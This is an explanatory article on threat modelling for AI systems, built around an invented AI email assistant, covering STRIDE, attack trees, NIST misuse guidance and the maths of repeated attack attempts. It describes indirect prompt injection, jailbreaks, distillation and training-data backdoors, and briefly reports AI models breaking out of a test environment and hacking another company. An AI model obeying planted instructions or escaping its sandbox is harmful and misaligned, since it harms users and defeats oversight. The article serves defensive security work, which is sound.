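# Threat modelling for AI systems as attackers multiply and attacks are automated

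## What a threat model of an AI system contains

Threat modelling is a method from computer security for working out, before an attack happens, what a system needs protection from. It produces a threat model, which is a written account of what a developer is protecting, who might attack it and how, and what the developer assumes those attackers can do. Software engineers have written threat models for decades, and developers of AI systems now write them for chatbots, for agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by using other software) and for the large models underneath both. Keeping a threat model up to date is a particular problem for AI developers, because within months of a system's release it can have far more users, and attackers can automate their work and acquire better tools.

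The classic definition of a threat model comes from *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for writers of internet standards. It defines a threat model by the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has: what information, how much computing power, and how much control over the system. Rescorla and Korver say a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. Nearly every security system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources, so a designer who excludes nothing can never finish. Rescorla and Korver's own threat model for the internet assumes that the attacker controls almost the whole communications channel and can read, delete, change or forge any message on it. It also assumes that the computers at either end are not compromised, because protecting against a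 compromised computer is so hard.

A threat model that omits an important threat can leave a system exposed even when its other defences are strong. Rescorla's *The Internet Threat Model* gives the example of papers kept in an unbreakable safe, in an office with a hidden video camera. The camera records the papers whenever their owner takes them out, however good the lock is.

### Assets, attackers, routes and assumptions

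Suppose a company sells an AI email assistant that reads a customer's messages, summarises them and can send replies. The assistant's threat model would have four parts.

Assets are the things worth protecting. For the email assistant, they include the customer's messages, the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), and the customer's reputation, since the assistant writes in the customer's name. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, Microsoft's guide to threat modelling, adds users' safety, their trust in what the system tells them, and the integrity of the actions an agent takes. Microsoft's security staff find that teams often under-protect trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

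A threat model needs a specific description of the attackers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI, classifies them by goal, knowledge and access. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, extract private information from it, or get round the restrictions its owner has set on its use. Attackers' knowledge ranges from having the model's weights to knowing almost nothing about the system. Access can mean control over some of the training data, the ability to send queries, control over documents or web pages that the system will read, or the ability to alter the model itself. Developers also have to describe the attackers' resources, which are money, time, computing power and skilled people. Many developers use these resources to sort attackers into capability tiers.

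Routes connect an attacker's access to an asset. For the email assistant, the inbox is a route, because anyone who knows the address can send text that the model will read. Engineers can find routes systematically with methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, and attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps.

Assumptions are what the developer takes for granted about the other three parts. The developer might assume that no outsider has the weights, that its own staff are honest, and that a stranger will send at most a few hundred hostile messages a day. Any of these may be false, and a colleague can only check those that somebody wrote down.

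A risk assessment often appears in the same document as a threat model, and it estimates how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two in its draft guidance for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Under this guidance, developers first compile threat profiles and then estimate likelihood and impact for each, counting only the risk that the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. Two teams that agree on a threat model can therefore still disagree about whether to release the AI model.

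A vulnerability list records known weaknesses, regardless of who might exploit them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities in the public entries of the AI Vulnerability Database, which does not yet cover systems in operation. The AI Incident Database, which records harms that people have reported, held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026. Both are useful raw material, but neither shows the email company which attackers its product should withstand. The vulnerability list is also so short that a weakness missing from it may simply be one that nobody has submitted.

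A red team is a group of people or programs that a developer employs to attack a system and find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The threat model determines what counts as a fair test. NIST advises developers to compare the red team's expertise, time and resources with those of the expected attacker, and to make the team's task easier where the team falls short. Without that comparison, a red team's failure to break in means little. For example, the failure of three contractors to break in during one week is poor evidence that an intelligence service would fail in a year.

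### Attacks on the system, and misuse by its users

A threat to an AI system is either an attack on the system itself or misuse, in which somebody with ordinary access uses the system to do harm that the developer forbids. This distinction is older than modern AI. Rescorla and Korver separated unauthorised usage from inappropriate usage, for example when a user who is allowed to send email sends viruses. NIST similarly distinguishes unauthorised access to a model from unauthorised use of it.

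Theft of the weights is a severe attack on the system because a thief can run the copy beyond the developer's control. Insiders are among those who could steal them. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Poisoning the training data is a slower attack. Developers collect data from many kinds of public sources, to which attackers can contribute, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoning a relatively small share of the data may be enough to change how a model behaves.

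Attackers can also plant hostile text in something an AI system will read, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that targeted both the human reader and AI assistants, with hidden instructions for the assistants. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described in July websites, found by the security company Zscaler, whose hidden text was meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Because the people who plant such text never log in to the system they attack, "unauthorised access" describes these attacks poorly, and it is safer to define them by their target.

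People can misuse an AI system without breaking into it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company had disrupted over the previous eight months, in which people used its Claude models maliciously. The cases include a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users, and surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The people behind them ranged from suspected state groups and commercial spyware vendors to individuals with political motives. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable or novel, so they are evidence of how varied misuse is, but not of how common it is.

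Developers use safeguards to stop or hinder misuse. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly any request. Safeguards are weakest on an open-weight model, one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer has no account to ban and can retrain the model to refuse less. NIST also cautions that once weights are widely available, a developer can do very little to take them back.

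Some attacks can be classed as either misuse or unauthorised access. One example is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Lawfare reported that Anthropic's share of this was 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer might also reach. Anthropic classes distillation as misuse because the copying happens through ordinary queries. Under NIST's definition it looks more like unauthorised access, which includes obtaining, without permission, information that substantially helps someone recreate a model.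 Either label works as long as the security team and the misuse team don't each assume the other is handling the problem.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

A tester can check conventional software against the rules its programmer wrote, but a model learns its behaviour from data, and its developer has no complete specification to test it against. NIST's guidance warns that people will use a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered, and that the capabilities relevant to misuse are hard to predict before training. Learned behaviour also weakens the separation between instructions and untrusted data on which older security depends. A language model receives both in a single stream, so it can treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an instruction. Every document an agent reads is therefore a possible route of attack.

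An AI system can also refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on the next, so a single pass in testing proves little. According to Microsoft's guide, a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a worldwide product. Microsoft concludes that teams should rank threats by impact alone instead of by likelihood times impact. The example supports the narrower conclusion that a likelihood per interaction is misleading unless teams multiply it by the number of interactions. A likelihood per year of operation would avoid this problem.

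Many products may be built on a single model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a weakness in the model can affect all of them, and each product adds weaknesses of its own. The model's developer cannot list every asset at stake, because other companies decide whether to connect the model to a calendar, a hospital database or a bank account.

Finally, attackers can use similar models as tools. They can practise in private on an open-weight model, and some of the attacks that work there also work on closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. They can also have one AI model write and refine jailbreaks for another, without needing a person for each attempt. Sometimes the attacker is itself an AI agent, so a list of attackers that contains only people and organisations is now incomplete. In July, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI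 models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company.

### From launch day to a stated period

A launch-day threat model describes the world at release, while a forward-looking one is based on assumptions about a stated future period, such as the next twelve months. At least six quantities can change in that time. The entries below are invented examples for the email assistant.

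| Quantity | On launch day | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 invited testers | 5 million customers, some through other companies' products |
| Attackers | A few curious testers | Criminals who have noticed the customers |
| Attempts per attacker | Dozens a day, typed by hand | Thousands a day, sent by software |
| Cost per attempt | Several minutes of a person's time | A fraction of a cent |
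| Attacker skill | Whatever the person knows | Whatever the best available tool can do |
| Connections | One mailbox | Mailbox, calendar, files and payments |

An increase in one of these quantities raises the others. Once the assistant can make payments, it is worth more to thieves, so more of them attack it, and one of them can then profit from building a tool that the rest can use. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were already developing such tools for attacks on AI agents.

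NIST's guidance suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk it anticipates in real use, partly because attackers may keep learning how to get around safeguards after release. But choosing the size of a margin doesn't establish how long it will last. A developer who doubles the assumed number of attempts still has to work out whether that covers three months of growth in attempts or three years.

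The difference matters most when a safeguard fails. Suppose the email company tests a filter with 10,000 hostile messages before launch and the filter blocks them all. A year later, hostile messages are getting through, although nobody has changed the filter or the model. The company then has to work out whether its threat model was wrong or is only out of date.

A threat model was wrong if one of its assumptions was already false at launch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, faced this problem with mass surveillance. After attacks came to light, the IETF's *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* used them to expand the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have. Attackers had those capabilities before defenders learned of them.

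A threat model is out of date if its assumptions were true at launch but no longer hold. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) argued that this had happened to the 2003 guidelines, which they considered still valid but no longer sufficient alone. This was partly because encryption had spread so far that attackers were turning to easier targets, including the computers at the ends of the channel, which Rescorla and Korver had ruled out of scope.

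A filter that passed testing can also fail later because attackers make more attempts, even if neither the filter nor their skill has changed. A filter that lets through one hostile message in a million has a 99% chance of blocking every message in a test of 10,000. If attackers send it 100 million such messages over the following year, about 100 will get through. Testers have no reason to look for so rare a failure if the threat model doesn't include the number of attempts.

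If a threat model covers only launch day, the people who wrote it can always reply to a later failure by saying that the world changed. Nobody can be expected to foresee a particular new attack, but a forward-looking threat model only has to set limits on the quantities and a date until which they hold. For example, it might say that no attacker will send the filter more than a million messages before 30 June. If someone sends two million in March, the threat model was wrong, but if that happens in September, the threat model had expired and whoever still relied on it made the mistake.

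## How a threat model is drawn up, step by step

The security engineer Adam Shostack, author of a standard textbook on threat modelling, organises the work around four questions: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job? The questions suit almost any system because they leave the choice of technique open, but a team with no other guidance can still answer them badly. Most named threat-modelling methods are more systematic ways of answering the second question.

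The email assistant is a good system to try them on, because it reads text from strangers and can act in its customer's name. In this example, it can also read the customer's files and attach them to messages. The company that sells it took a ready-made model from another developer, trained it further on office correspondence, and runs it on its own servers. All figures for the assistant are invented.

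### Drawing the system

An engineer usually starts with a data-flow diagram, a map of the system's parts and the data that passes between them. In words, the assistant's diagram looks like this:

1. Anyone who knows the customer's address can send an email to the inbox.
2. The customer types a request, for example for a summary of the week's messages from a landlord.
3. The company's software fetches the emails and files that seem relevant, and joins them to the request and to the company's own standing instructions. The result is one long text, the prompt.
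4. The model reads the prompt and writes an answer, which may include a command such as sending a reply with a file attached.
5. The software carries out the command through the customer's account.
6. The company keeps a log of prompts and answers, and uses some of it to train the next version of the model.

The engineer then marks the trust boundaries, which are the points where data from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. An obvious one is the inbox, which every email program has. Prompt assembly matters more, because it puts a stranger's words in the same stream of text as the customer's and the company's. Microsoft treats this step as a security boundary in its own right, and adds that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries.

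Another boundary lies where the model's answer turns into an action. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security company NCC Group, argues that designers should treat a language model as a potential threat actor and deny it anything they would not give an attacker. Taken literally, this would rule out the email assistant, since nobody would give an attacker the customer's mailbox. A weaker version is workable. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the software handles the model's answer as if the stranger had written it. The software can show the customer a summary, but it has to ask the customer before it sends a file to a new address.

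The last boundary lies between the log and the training of the next model. Engineers can easily leave it out, especially if a different team added the log after the design documents were finished. Microsoft advises modelling the system as it really operates, which here means asking the people who run it.

The company can also use the diagram to add to its list of assets, which already includes the customer's messages, the model's weights and the customer's reputation. The additions are the customer's files, the ability to send messages from the customer's account, the standing instructions, the log, and the computing capacity that each prompt uses.

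### Finding what can go wrong

The STRIDE checklist takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat. An engineer considers all six for each part and flow in the diagram.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes under the name of the customer's manager, and the assistant treats the message as the manager's |
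| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone changes a bank account number in a shared file before the assistant quotes it |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | A customer denies sending a message, and the log doesn't show whether the customer or the assistant wrote it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who should not have it | The assistant attaches a confidential file to a reply to a stranger |
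| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Thousands of very long emails use up the capacity that other customers need |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond one's permissions | A stranger, who may only deliver mail, gets the assistant to send mail from the customer's account |

The checklist helps find threats that a team worried about hackers would skip. One is repudiation, which becomes a real problem once software can write in a person's name. Another is denial of service. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) compared three threat-modelling methods on one system that used generative AI. All three flagged denial of service at the same two processes, mainly because both ran resource-intensive model operations on input from outside. The assistant also runs such an operation on outside input each time it reads an email.

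A threat's severity depends on the product, so a team cannot copy ratings from a published list. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, applies STRIDE to particular scenarios and rescores each threat. Token wasting, in which an attacker makes a model process text at its owner's expense, scored higher in one scenario than in the general list because the attacker needed no privileges there. Anyone can email the assistant's customers, so the company should use the higher score.

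STRIDE fits some AI attacks awkwardly. A hostile instruction in an email can count as spoofing, tampering or elevation of privilege, so a team may record it three times or assume someone else has recorded it. Poisoned training data has no category of its own, although *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* shows that it can go under tampering. Misuse is a larger gap, because a customer who has the assistant write fraudulent invoices is using their own account, with permission, and this may not fall under any of the six categories. STRIDE also contains no quantities, so a threat that one person might attempt once looks the same as one that software will attempt every second.

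To draw an attack tree, the engineer writes one bad outcome at the root and works backwards through the ways an attacker could reach it. The tree can also hold quantities, such as the attacker's costs. Where the attacker can choose between branches, the cost of reaching the goal is the cost of the cheapest branch. Where the attacker needs several steps, their costs add up. Suppose the bad outcome is that a stranger obtains a confidential file from a law firm whose staff use the assistant.

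| Branch | Cost if a person writes each message | Cost if software writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe an employee | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Take over a lawyer's account | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Get the assistant to send the file | $4 million | $2,000 |

In the last row, one hostile message in a million gets past the company's filter and the model obeys half of those, so an attacker needs to send two million messages on average. At $2 of a person's time per message, the attack costs $4 million. At a tenth of a cent per message, it costs $2,000, and the assistant becomes the cheapest way in. A company that drew the tree when messages cost $2 each would sensibly spend its budget on protecting accounts, but a year later that would be the wrong branch to defend.

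Attackers are limited by time as well as money. One who can send only 5,000 messages a day would need 400 days to send two million, so the tree should record both time and cost. Trees also contain only the branches that somebody thought of, and they become expensive to maintain. Grofsky (2025), a study of automated threat modelling, notes that attack trees need more computation as systems grow more complex, which makes them slower and more expensive to use.

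Engineers can look for branches they have missed in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used against AI systems in real attacks or in demonstrations by security researchers. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue and arranges the techniques by stage, from reconnaissance to the theft of data and other damage. A team takes an attack from the catalogue and checks whether somebody could carry out every step of it on the team's own product.

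A natural attack to check would be the phishing emails that Barracuda found, which contain hidden instructions for AI assistants. The attacker first has to learn that the law firm uses an assistant. If the company adds a line advertising the assistant at the foot of every message it sends, anyone who has received one knows. Next, the hostile text has to reach the model, which it does as soon as the assistant reads the inbox. Finally, data has to get out, and the assistant can send files. The attack is therefore possible, and the team has also found a small weakness, the advertising line, that it could easily have missed with STRIDE.

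A team can hardly dismiss a catalogued technique as fanciful, because somebody has already made it work. But a catalogue contains only what people have noticed and reported, and an entry does not show how often the attack happens. Catalogues also go out of date. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks, which focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. The previous edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, was less than two years old.

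*Threat Modeling for AI*, by three Intel researchers (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), identifies another drawback of working from a catalogue. The team has to go through the whole product again for each new attack, including suppliers' parts, which it can't see into. The paper's asset-centred method starts instead with a list of what an attacker could do to each AI asset: read it, change it, or only add to it. The team then breaks each known attack down into the capabilities it requires. An attack is in scope if the list contains all of them.

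Their example is a backdoor, in which an attacker plants training data containing a trigger so that the model later misbehaves whenever the trigger appears in its input. The attack works only if the attacker can both add to the training data and later put the trigger into something the model reads. Applying the method to the email assistant shows that a stranger may be able to do both just by sending mail, because the company trains on its logs and the logs contain strangers' emails. An engineer using STRIDE might have found this under tampering, but only by connecting two events that happen months apart at opposite ends of the diagram.

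If the company stops training on customers' mail, strangers lose the first ability. The ready-made model remains a risk, because the company cannot inspect how its developer trained it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues would have the company write down what it assumes about this developer and why. Good reasons include the developer's reputation, records of where the model and its data came from, and how much outside researchers have studied the model. A team can reuse these assumptions in several products if it checks that the reasons still hold.

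The method suits agents, which often gain new connections after release. When somebody discovers a new attack, the team breaks it down once into the capabilities it requires and compares these with its existing list. When the assistant gains access to a calendar, the team extends the list and compares it with the attacks it already knows. But the method records each capability only as present or absent, so it treats a stranger who can send ten emails the same as one who can send ten million. The published procedure also checks each required capability separately against everything any attacker could do. Unless the team records who holds each capability, as the researchers advise, it may count an attack that would need the combined capabilities of a stranger and an employee who have never met.

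The evidence for the method is still thin. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied it to one system, a tool that answers questions using a company's documents, and concluded that the filters around its language model were a weak point. They did not compare their result with that of a second team using another method.

### Deciding what to do about it

The company must answer Shostack's third question for each threat. It can remove a feature, limit it, monitor it, or accept the risk. Microsoft recommends deciding early on a few things the system must never do. It also recommends limiting the damage from a failure, since nobody can make a language model behave perfectly.

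For the email assistant, one such rule might be that it never sends a file to a new address unless the customer approves. The rule helps against several threats, including the disclosure of files, the backdoor and the cheapest branch of the attack tree. Suppose one customer in a hundred approves a hostile request without looking properly. The attacker now needs 200 million messages instead of two million, and the cost rises from $2,000 to $200,000. Taking over a lawyer's account, at $3,000, is once again the cheapest attack. The law firm's files still aren't safe, but the main weakness is again passwords, which the company knows how to protect.

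### When the customer is the attacker

Customer approval does not help when the customer is causing the harm. NIST's January 2025 draft guidance, AI 800-1, is better suited to misuse. Its threat profiles and risk estimates are based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

The forecast relies on proxy models, which are models already in use that resemble the planned one. NIST advises developers to find out how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards work. Widely used and well-studied models come first, but weaker ones are also worth examining, because a risk that a weaker model already poses deserves priority. The email company could look at a rival's assistant that has been on sale for a year, but it should be careful with the numbers, because a rival that reports few cases of fraud may have few fraudsters or may not have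 looked for them.

A threat profile has four parts: the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's part in each task, and the harm itself. One profile for the assistant might describe a small criminal group that opens accounts and sends false invoices to businesses, which then lose money.

| Task | What the assistant adds |
|---|---|
| Choose businesses to target | Very little, since lists of businesses are easy to buy |
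| Write a convincing message to each one | Minutes of work instead of hours |
| Send the messages | An email service with a good reputation |
| Answer the replies | Quick answers in the victim's language |
| Receive and move the money | Nothing |

Breaking the crime into tasks shows where the model matters. NIST warns that a model often helps with only some of the tasks in a chain, and suggests looking for the bottlenecks that the model would remove. The last row of the table shows a bottleneck that the assistant does not remove. If the group can only move the money from ten frauds a month, it gains little from writing a thousand invoices.

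The same capability can belong in several profiles. NIST's example is software that finds vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a state would use in different ways. The assistant's ability to summarise a mailbox could also help a jealous partner who knows the customer's password and wants years of private messages condensed into one page. The partner needs no technical skill, and the chain of tasks is very short. This profile could easily involve more people than the invoice fraud.

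NIST therefore includes the number of malicious actors among the factors for assessing likelihood, along with their motives and abilities, the barriers in their way, and the other tools they could use. The other tools can greatly change the result. If the criminal group could get equally good invoices from an open-weight model, the assistant's help with writing adds almost no risk, and most of the risk it does add comes from the reputable email service. The company would then reduce risk more by limiting how many messages a new account can send than by training the model to refuse to write invoices.

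NIST distinguishes three ways a model can increase the scale of cyber misuse. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts in the same time. Attainment raises the share of attempts that succeed. Accessibility increases the number of people who can attack. The invoice fraud could involve all three, since a model could help the group work faster, make its messages more convincing, and allow people who write poorly to join.

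In NIST's worked example of automation, a model takes over a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If invoice fraud of this kind costs businesses $1 million a year without the model, the extra risk would be $250,000 a year. NIST adds that the real effect will probably differ from this figure. It could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to defraud, or larger, because attacks that take less time may attract more attackers. Developers who want to combine such effects properly need a quantitative risk model.

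AI 800-1 is still a draft. NIST released a first version in July 2024 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts. The consultation on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. No later version appears to have followed. The draft relies on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, a few days after the consultation opened.

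NIST's newer *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft of 24 November that is open for comment until 22 February, covers some of the same material. It deals with measuring uplift, the extra risk that a model brings. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) Until NIST finishes either draft, a company that uses AI 800-1 is working from a document nearly two years old. The sequence of forecast, profile and assessment has stayed more useful than any list of capabilities would have, because the company fills it in with evidence from current models.

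### Putting dates on the assumptions

All these methods produce assumptions, and most of them describe the present. To make the threat model forward-looking, the company gives each assumption a present value, an expected value in twelve months, a source, and an observation that would show it to be false. Three rows of the email company's table might look like this:

| Assumption | At launch | In 12 months | Source | Observation that would show it false |
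|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails that one attacker sends in a day | At most 40 | At most 5,000 | Filter logs from the test period, and the growth a similar product saw in its first year | One attacker sends more than 5,000 in a day within the 12 months |
| Accounts that customers use for fraud | 0 of 2,000 | At most 500 of 5 million | The share of accounts that a rival has banned for fraud | The company bans a 501st account for fraud within the 12 months |
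| Customers who approve a hostile request to send a file | 1 in 100 | At most 1 in 20, as people get used to clicking "yes" | A test with harmless fake requests, and a guess by the head of design | More than 1 in 20 approve in one of the tests, which the company repeats every three months |

The company can then redo the attack tree with next year's values. If one customer in 20 approves a hostile request, the attacker needs 40 million messages, which cost $40,000 at a tenth of a cent each. That is a fifth of the earlier figure but still far more than the $3,000 for taking over an account, so the approval rule should be enough for the year. If the price per message also fell to a twentieth of what it is now, the cost would drop to $2,000 and the rule would no longer be enough. The company should therefore list the price of a message in a separate row.

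The expected values are the weakest part of the table, and some will be guesses. Labelling one "a guess by the head of design" is better than leaving its source blank, because colleagues then know whom to question. The team should also record how uncertain each value is, as NIST recommends for capability forecasts.

Each observation has to be something the company would notice. The assumption "No outsider has the weights" is hard to test, because a thief who has copied them has good reason to keep quiet. The company can write down the nearest visible sign, such as a large unexplained transfer from its servers, but a year without seeing one is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

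The first row has a similar problem. Filter logs include only the hostile emails that the filter recognises, so a new kind of attack could exceed 5,000 emails a day without appearing in them. An attacker who uses a hundred addresses also looks like a hundred attackers. The company could have somebody read a random sample of the emails that got through, and group senders whose messages are nearly identical. Neither check is perfect, but without them the company might not notice if the assumption was false.

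After the twelve months, the company can check its work against the table, as Shostack's fourth question calls for. NIST suggests a similar exercise with proxy models, comparing earlier risk assessments with what happened after release. If the company finds that its forecasts of hostile email were ten times too low, it can use that finding in the next table.

### Having an AI system draft the threat model

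Doing all this by hand is slow, and many companies don't do it for most of their software. Grofsky cites a survey in which only 10% of IT leaders were confident that their threat modelling covered most of their applications. Several research groups have therefore had language models draft threat models. A useful tool should list only real threats, and should list most of them. Researchers have found it easier to test whether the listed threats are real than whether the list includes most of the real ones.

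Grofsky built AegisShield, a tool that generates threats using STRIDE and links them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques used in cyberattacks. The test compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read than the experts' threats and similar in meaning. Some similarity is to be expected, because with about 33 generated threats for each expert one, even a mediocre tool would produce some close matches. The tool also linked 85.4% of the generated threats to a technique in ATT&CK. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a threat can match a catalogue entry and still be irrelevant to the system in question, and it doesn't show how many threats the tool missed.

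*Auspex* (2025) describes a tool that drafts a table of threats for an expert to work from. Experts judged whether each threat was realistic or a false positive, and rated the tool as a whole. They agreed that its descriptions were clear, and mostly agreed that it improved the work when used alongside their own expertise. This design is better suited to catching invented threats, because somebody who knows the system judges each one, but it is poorly suited to finding omissions. An expert who starts from the tool's table may also be less likely to think of threats outside it.

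Results on a narrower task were less encouraging. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight language models could sort threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE's categories. The 52 configurations varied in model size, specialist training, prompt and the method for selecting each word. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling, and some outputs were invalid. Some of the models were small, so the results don't establish how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. They are still a reason not to assume that a bigger model or specialist training will fix a tool's mistakes.

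To count missed threats, researchers need a system whose weaknesses they already know. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses deliberately insecure applications and checks the output of threat modelling against their known flaws. The list of flaws doesn't depend on one expert's opinion, but matching threats to flaws takes judgement, because a threat model describes a design while most known flaws are in the code. The best-known practice applications also have published solutions, which a language model may have seen in training.

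The email company can run a small version of this test. Its engineers might list 20 threats they found by hand, including the backdoor through the training logs, and then give the tool only the data-flow diagram. If the tool finds 12 of the 20, they know not to rely on it alone. If it finds all 20, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar threats, at 95% confidence. The test covers only threats the engineers found, so it is worth reading the tool's other suggestions before discarding them.

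## How risk grows with the number of attackers and attempts

The email company's table sets limits on quantities such as hostile emails per attacker and fraudulent accounts. To work out what those limits mean for its risk, the company has to distinguish four numbers. Users are everyone with access to the system. Attackers are those who try to break into it or misuse it. They need not be users, since strangers can send hostile email too. Attempts per attacker is how many times each attacker tries in a given period, such as a week. Total attempts is the number of attackers multiplied by the average attempts per attacker.

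If all attempts are equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds depends only on the total number of attempts. A company still needs to know how those attempts are divided among attackers, because it can quickly block one sender of a million messages but would struggle to block ten thousand people who send a hundred each.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability, p, and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

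1 − (1 − p)^N

When N × p is much smaller than 1, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is very close to N × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. The risk levels off as N × p passes 1, because a probability can't go above 100%.

Suppose that at launch the email company has 10 attackers, each sending its filter 50 hostile messages a week, and that one in a million gets through. That makes 500 attempts a week, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.05%. A year later, 200 attackers use software to send 5,000 messages each per week. The total is now a million a week, and the chance of at least one success is 63%. There are 20 times as many attackers, each making 100 times as many attempts, so the total has grown by a factor of 2,000.

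To bring the risk back to 0.05% a week, the company would need a filter that lets through only one message in two billion. That rate would be very hard to prove. If testers send n messages and none gets through, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 ÷ n, so they would have to send six billion messages without a failure. Reducing the number of attempts may be easier. If the company limited each of the 200 attackers to 50 messages a week, it would face 10,000 attempts, and the old filter would give a weekly risk of 1%.

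The formula becomes less useful once a success is nearly certain. At a million attempts a week, the chance of at least one success in a year is practically 100%, and doubling the number of attackers barely changes it. But the expected number of successes, N × p, doubles from 52 a year with 200 attackers to 104 with 400.

The assumption that attempts are independent also needs checking. A deterministic filter that blocks a message once will block it every time, so sending the same message a thousand times counts as one attempt. A language model's answers to the same request vary, so each repeat is a new attempt.

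Attempts by different attackers are not independent if their success depends on the same hidden flaw. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its filter has a flaw that lets through one message in 10,000, and a 99% chance that nothing gets through. The average chance of success per attempt, p, is still one in a million. But with a million attempts a week, the chance of at least one success is about 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, about 100 messages get through every week. Attempts also stop being independent when attackers tell each other what works.

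### When some requests are easier to break than others

A chatbot's safeguards resist some harmful requests much better than others. Researchers who study repeated attacks therefore measure the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If every request had a 9% chance of success per attempt, 99.99% of them would succeed within 100 attempts. In practice, ASR@N rises more slowly as N grows, because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are hard.

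Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own probability of success. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − p)^N over that distribution gives, for large N,

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

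The left-hand side is the share of requests for which all N attempts fail. The constant C equals Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α determines how quickly the share falls as N grows, and α is small when many requests have a success probability very close to zero.

In one simulation, Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4. The average success rate for a single attempt is α ÷ (α + β), or 9%, and C is about 1.69. The table compares the law with the assumption that every request is equally easy.

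| Attempts on each request | ASR if every request has a 9% chance per attempt | ASR if chances vary (α = 0.4, β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96% |

Under these settings, halving the number of holdouts takes 5.7 times as many attempts. With α at 0.8 it would take only 2.4 times as many. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and associates a small α with fast-growing risk, but the paper's own formula shows that a small α means slow growth.)

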